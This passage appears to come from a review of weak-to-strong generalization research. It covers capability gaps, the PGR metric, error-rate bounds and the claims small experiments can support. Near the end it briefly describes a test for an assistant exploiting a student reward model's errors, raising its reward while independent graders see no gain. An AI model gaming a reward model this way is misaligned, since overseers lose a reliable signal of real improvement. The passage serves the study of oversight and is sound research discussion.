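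The case against a close resemblance starts with the claim that weak-to-strong generalization must eventually disappear as the capability gap widens. The LessWrong post gives the example of a weak model that assigns equal probability to a coin always landing heads and always landing tails. Labels sampled one at a time from its predictions look like flips of a fair coin. A student that can represent only the same two possibilities can't imitate those labels, but a much stronger student can also represent a fair coin. With a wide enough gap and enough data, the student should learn to copy its supervisor, so success at a small gap might not carry over to a large one.

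Experiments have to determine how wide a gap between supervisor and model is too wide. Burns and colleagues plan to align the first model that can automate alignment research, which they suggest might mean bridging a gap of at most four orders of magnitude in compute. Their experiments covered a wider gap than that. EleutherAI's pair of models, with a compute ratio of about 250, covers less than two and a half orders of magnitude. These ratios are only a rough guide, because nobody knows how to express the gap between a person and a future model in units of compute.

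The post also suggests limiting the total influence of the weak labels by making each new label count for less. Suppose the first label doubles the odds of some hypothesis, the second multiplies them by √2, the third by the square root of that, and so on. The odds can then never rise more than fourfold, however many labels follow. This would stop the labels from pushing the student all the way to imitation, but the post doesn't test the idea, and its author doesn't expect it to help with superhuman performance.

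Forum users disagree about whether weak-to-strong generalization is an alignment technique. Some treat it as a family of methods that complements scalable oversight. Others see it as a model of the oversight problem, useful for testing methods but not a method itself. Still others see it as a phenomenon that a technique could exploit once someone specified who provides the labels and how the student uses them. This last view fits the replications best, since most of them measure what happens under ordinary fine-tuning.

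The usual measure of success is accuracy, so this work may be about making models more capable rather than about alignment. The LessWrong post argues that the research matters for alignment because people can't provide reliable labels for human values, but adds that progress on weak-to-strong generalization wouldn't necessarily solve alignment. A student could become better at judging science questions without becoming more honest.

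### What each claim needs

Small experiments could support three different claims, and the evidence that is enough for one may be far too little for another.

Showing that weak-to-strong generalization exists requires students that beat their supervisors on several datasets, model pairs and seeds. The students should also beat the strong model before it was trained on the supervisors' labels, to show that the labels helped. Small open models are enough to establish this for models supervising models. Extending the claim to human supervision requires human labels on tasks where the student knows more than the people labeling.

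When a small experiment finds that method A beats method B, equal tuning and held-out datasets make the comparison fair, but they don't show that A would also win in real oversight. To support that conclusion, the ranking should hold when the experiment moves closer to the real problem, with human labels, a wider gap between supervisor and student, unfamiliar tasks or a larger student. It often may not, since the confidence loss helps more at some gaps than others, and a method from Wen and colleagues' automated search brought no clear gain on a production model. Methods for human overseers also need testing with people, who tend to defer to a model in ways that a simulated overseer may not.

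Comparing more than two methods better tests whether a small experiment predicts how methods will rank in a larger one. If the small experiment had no predictive value, two methods would still rank in the same order in both experiments half the time, but five would do so only once in 120 tries.

A high PGR can't establish that a method is safe to rely on. A student with a PGR of 1 only matches the strong ceiling, and in Goel and colleagues' experiments the ceiling model was wrong on about 14% of questions. Even if a student makes no errors on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 errors over a million similar decisions. This calculation also assumes that real use resembles the test, and the differences described above put that in doubt.

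Burns and colleagues write that trust in high-stakes settings will also require understanding when and why a method works. Researchers would have to look for failures deliberately, as Canavan and colleagues did when they found that no method they tested held up reliably. Burns and colleagues also propose using the student as a reward model and training an assistant to score well with it. If the assistant's reward keeps rising while independent graders see no improvement, the assistant is exploiting the student's errors. A small project could run this test on a task with an answer key, but passing wouldn't show that the student is safe to use where no answer key exists.
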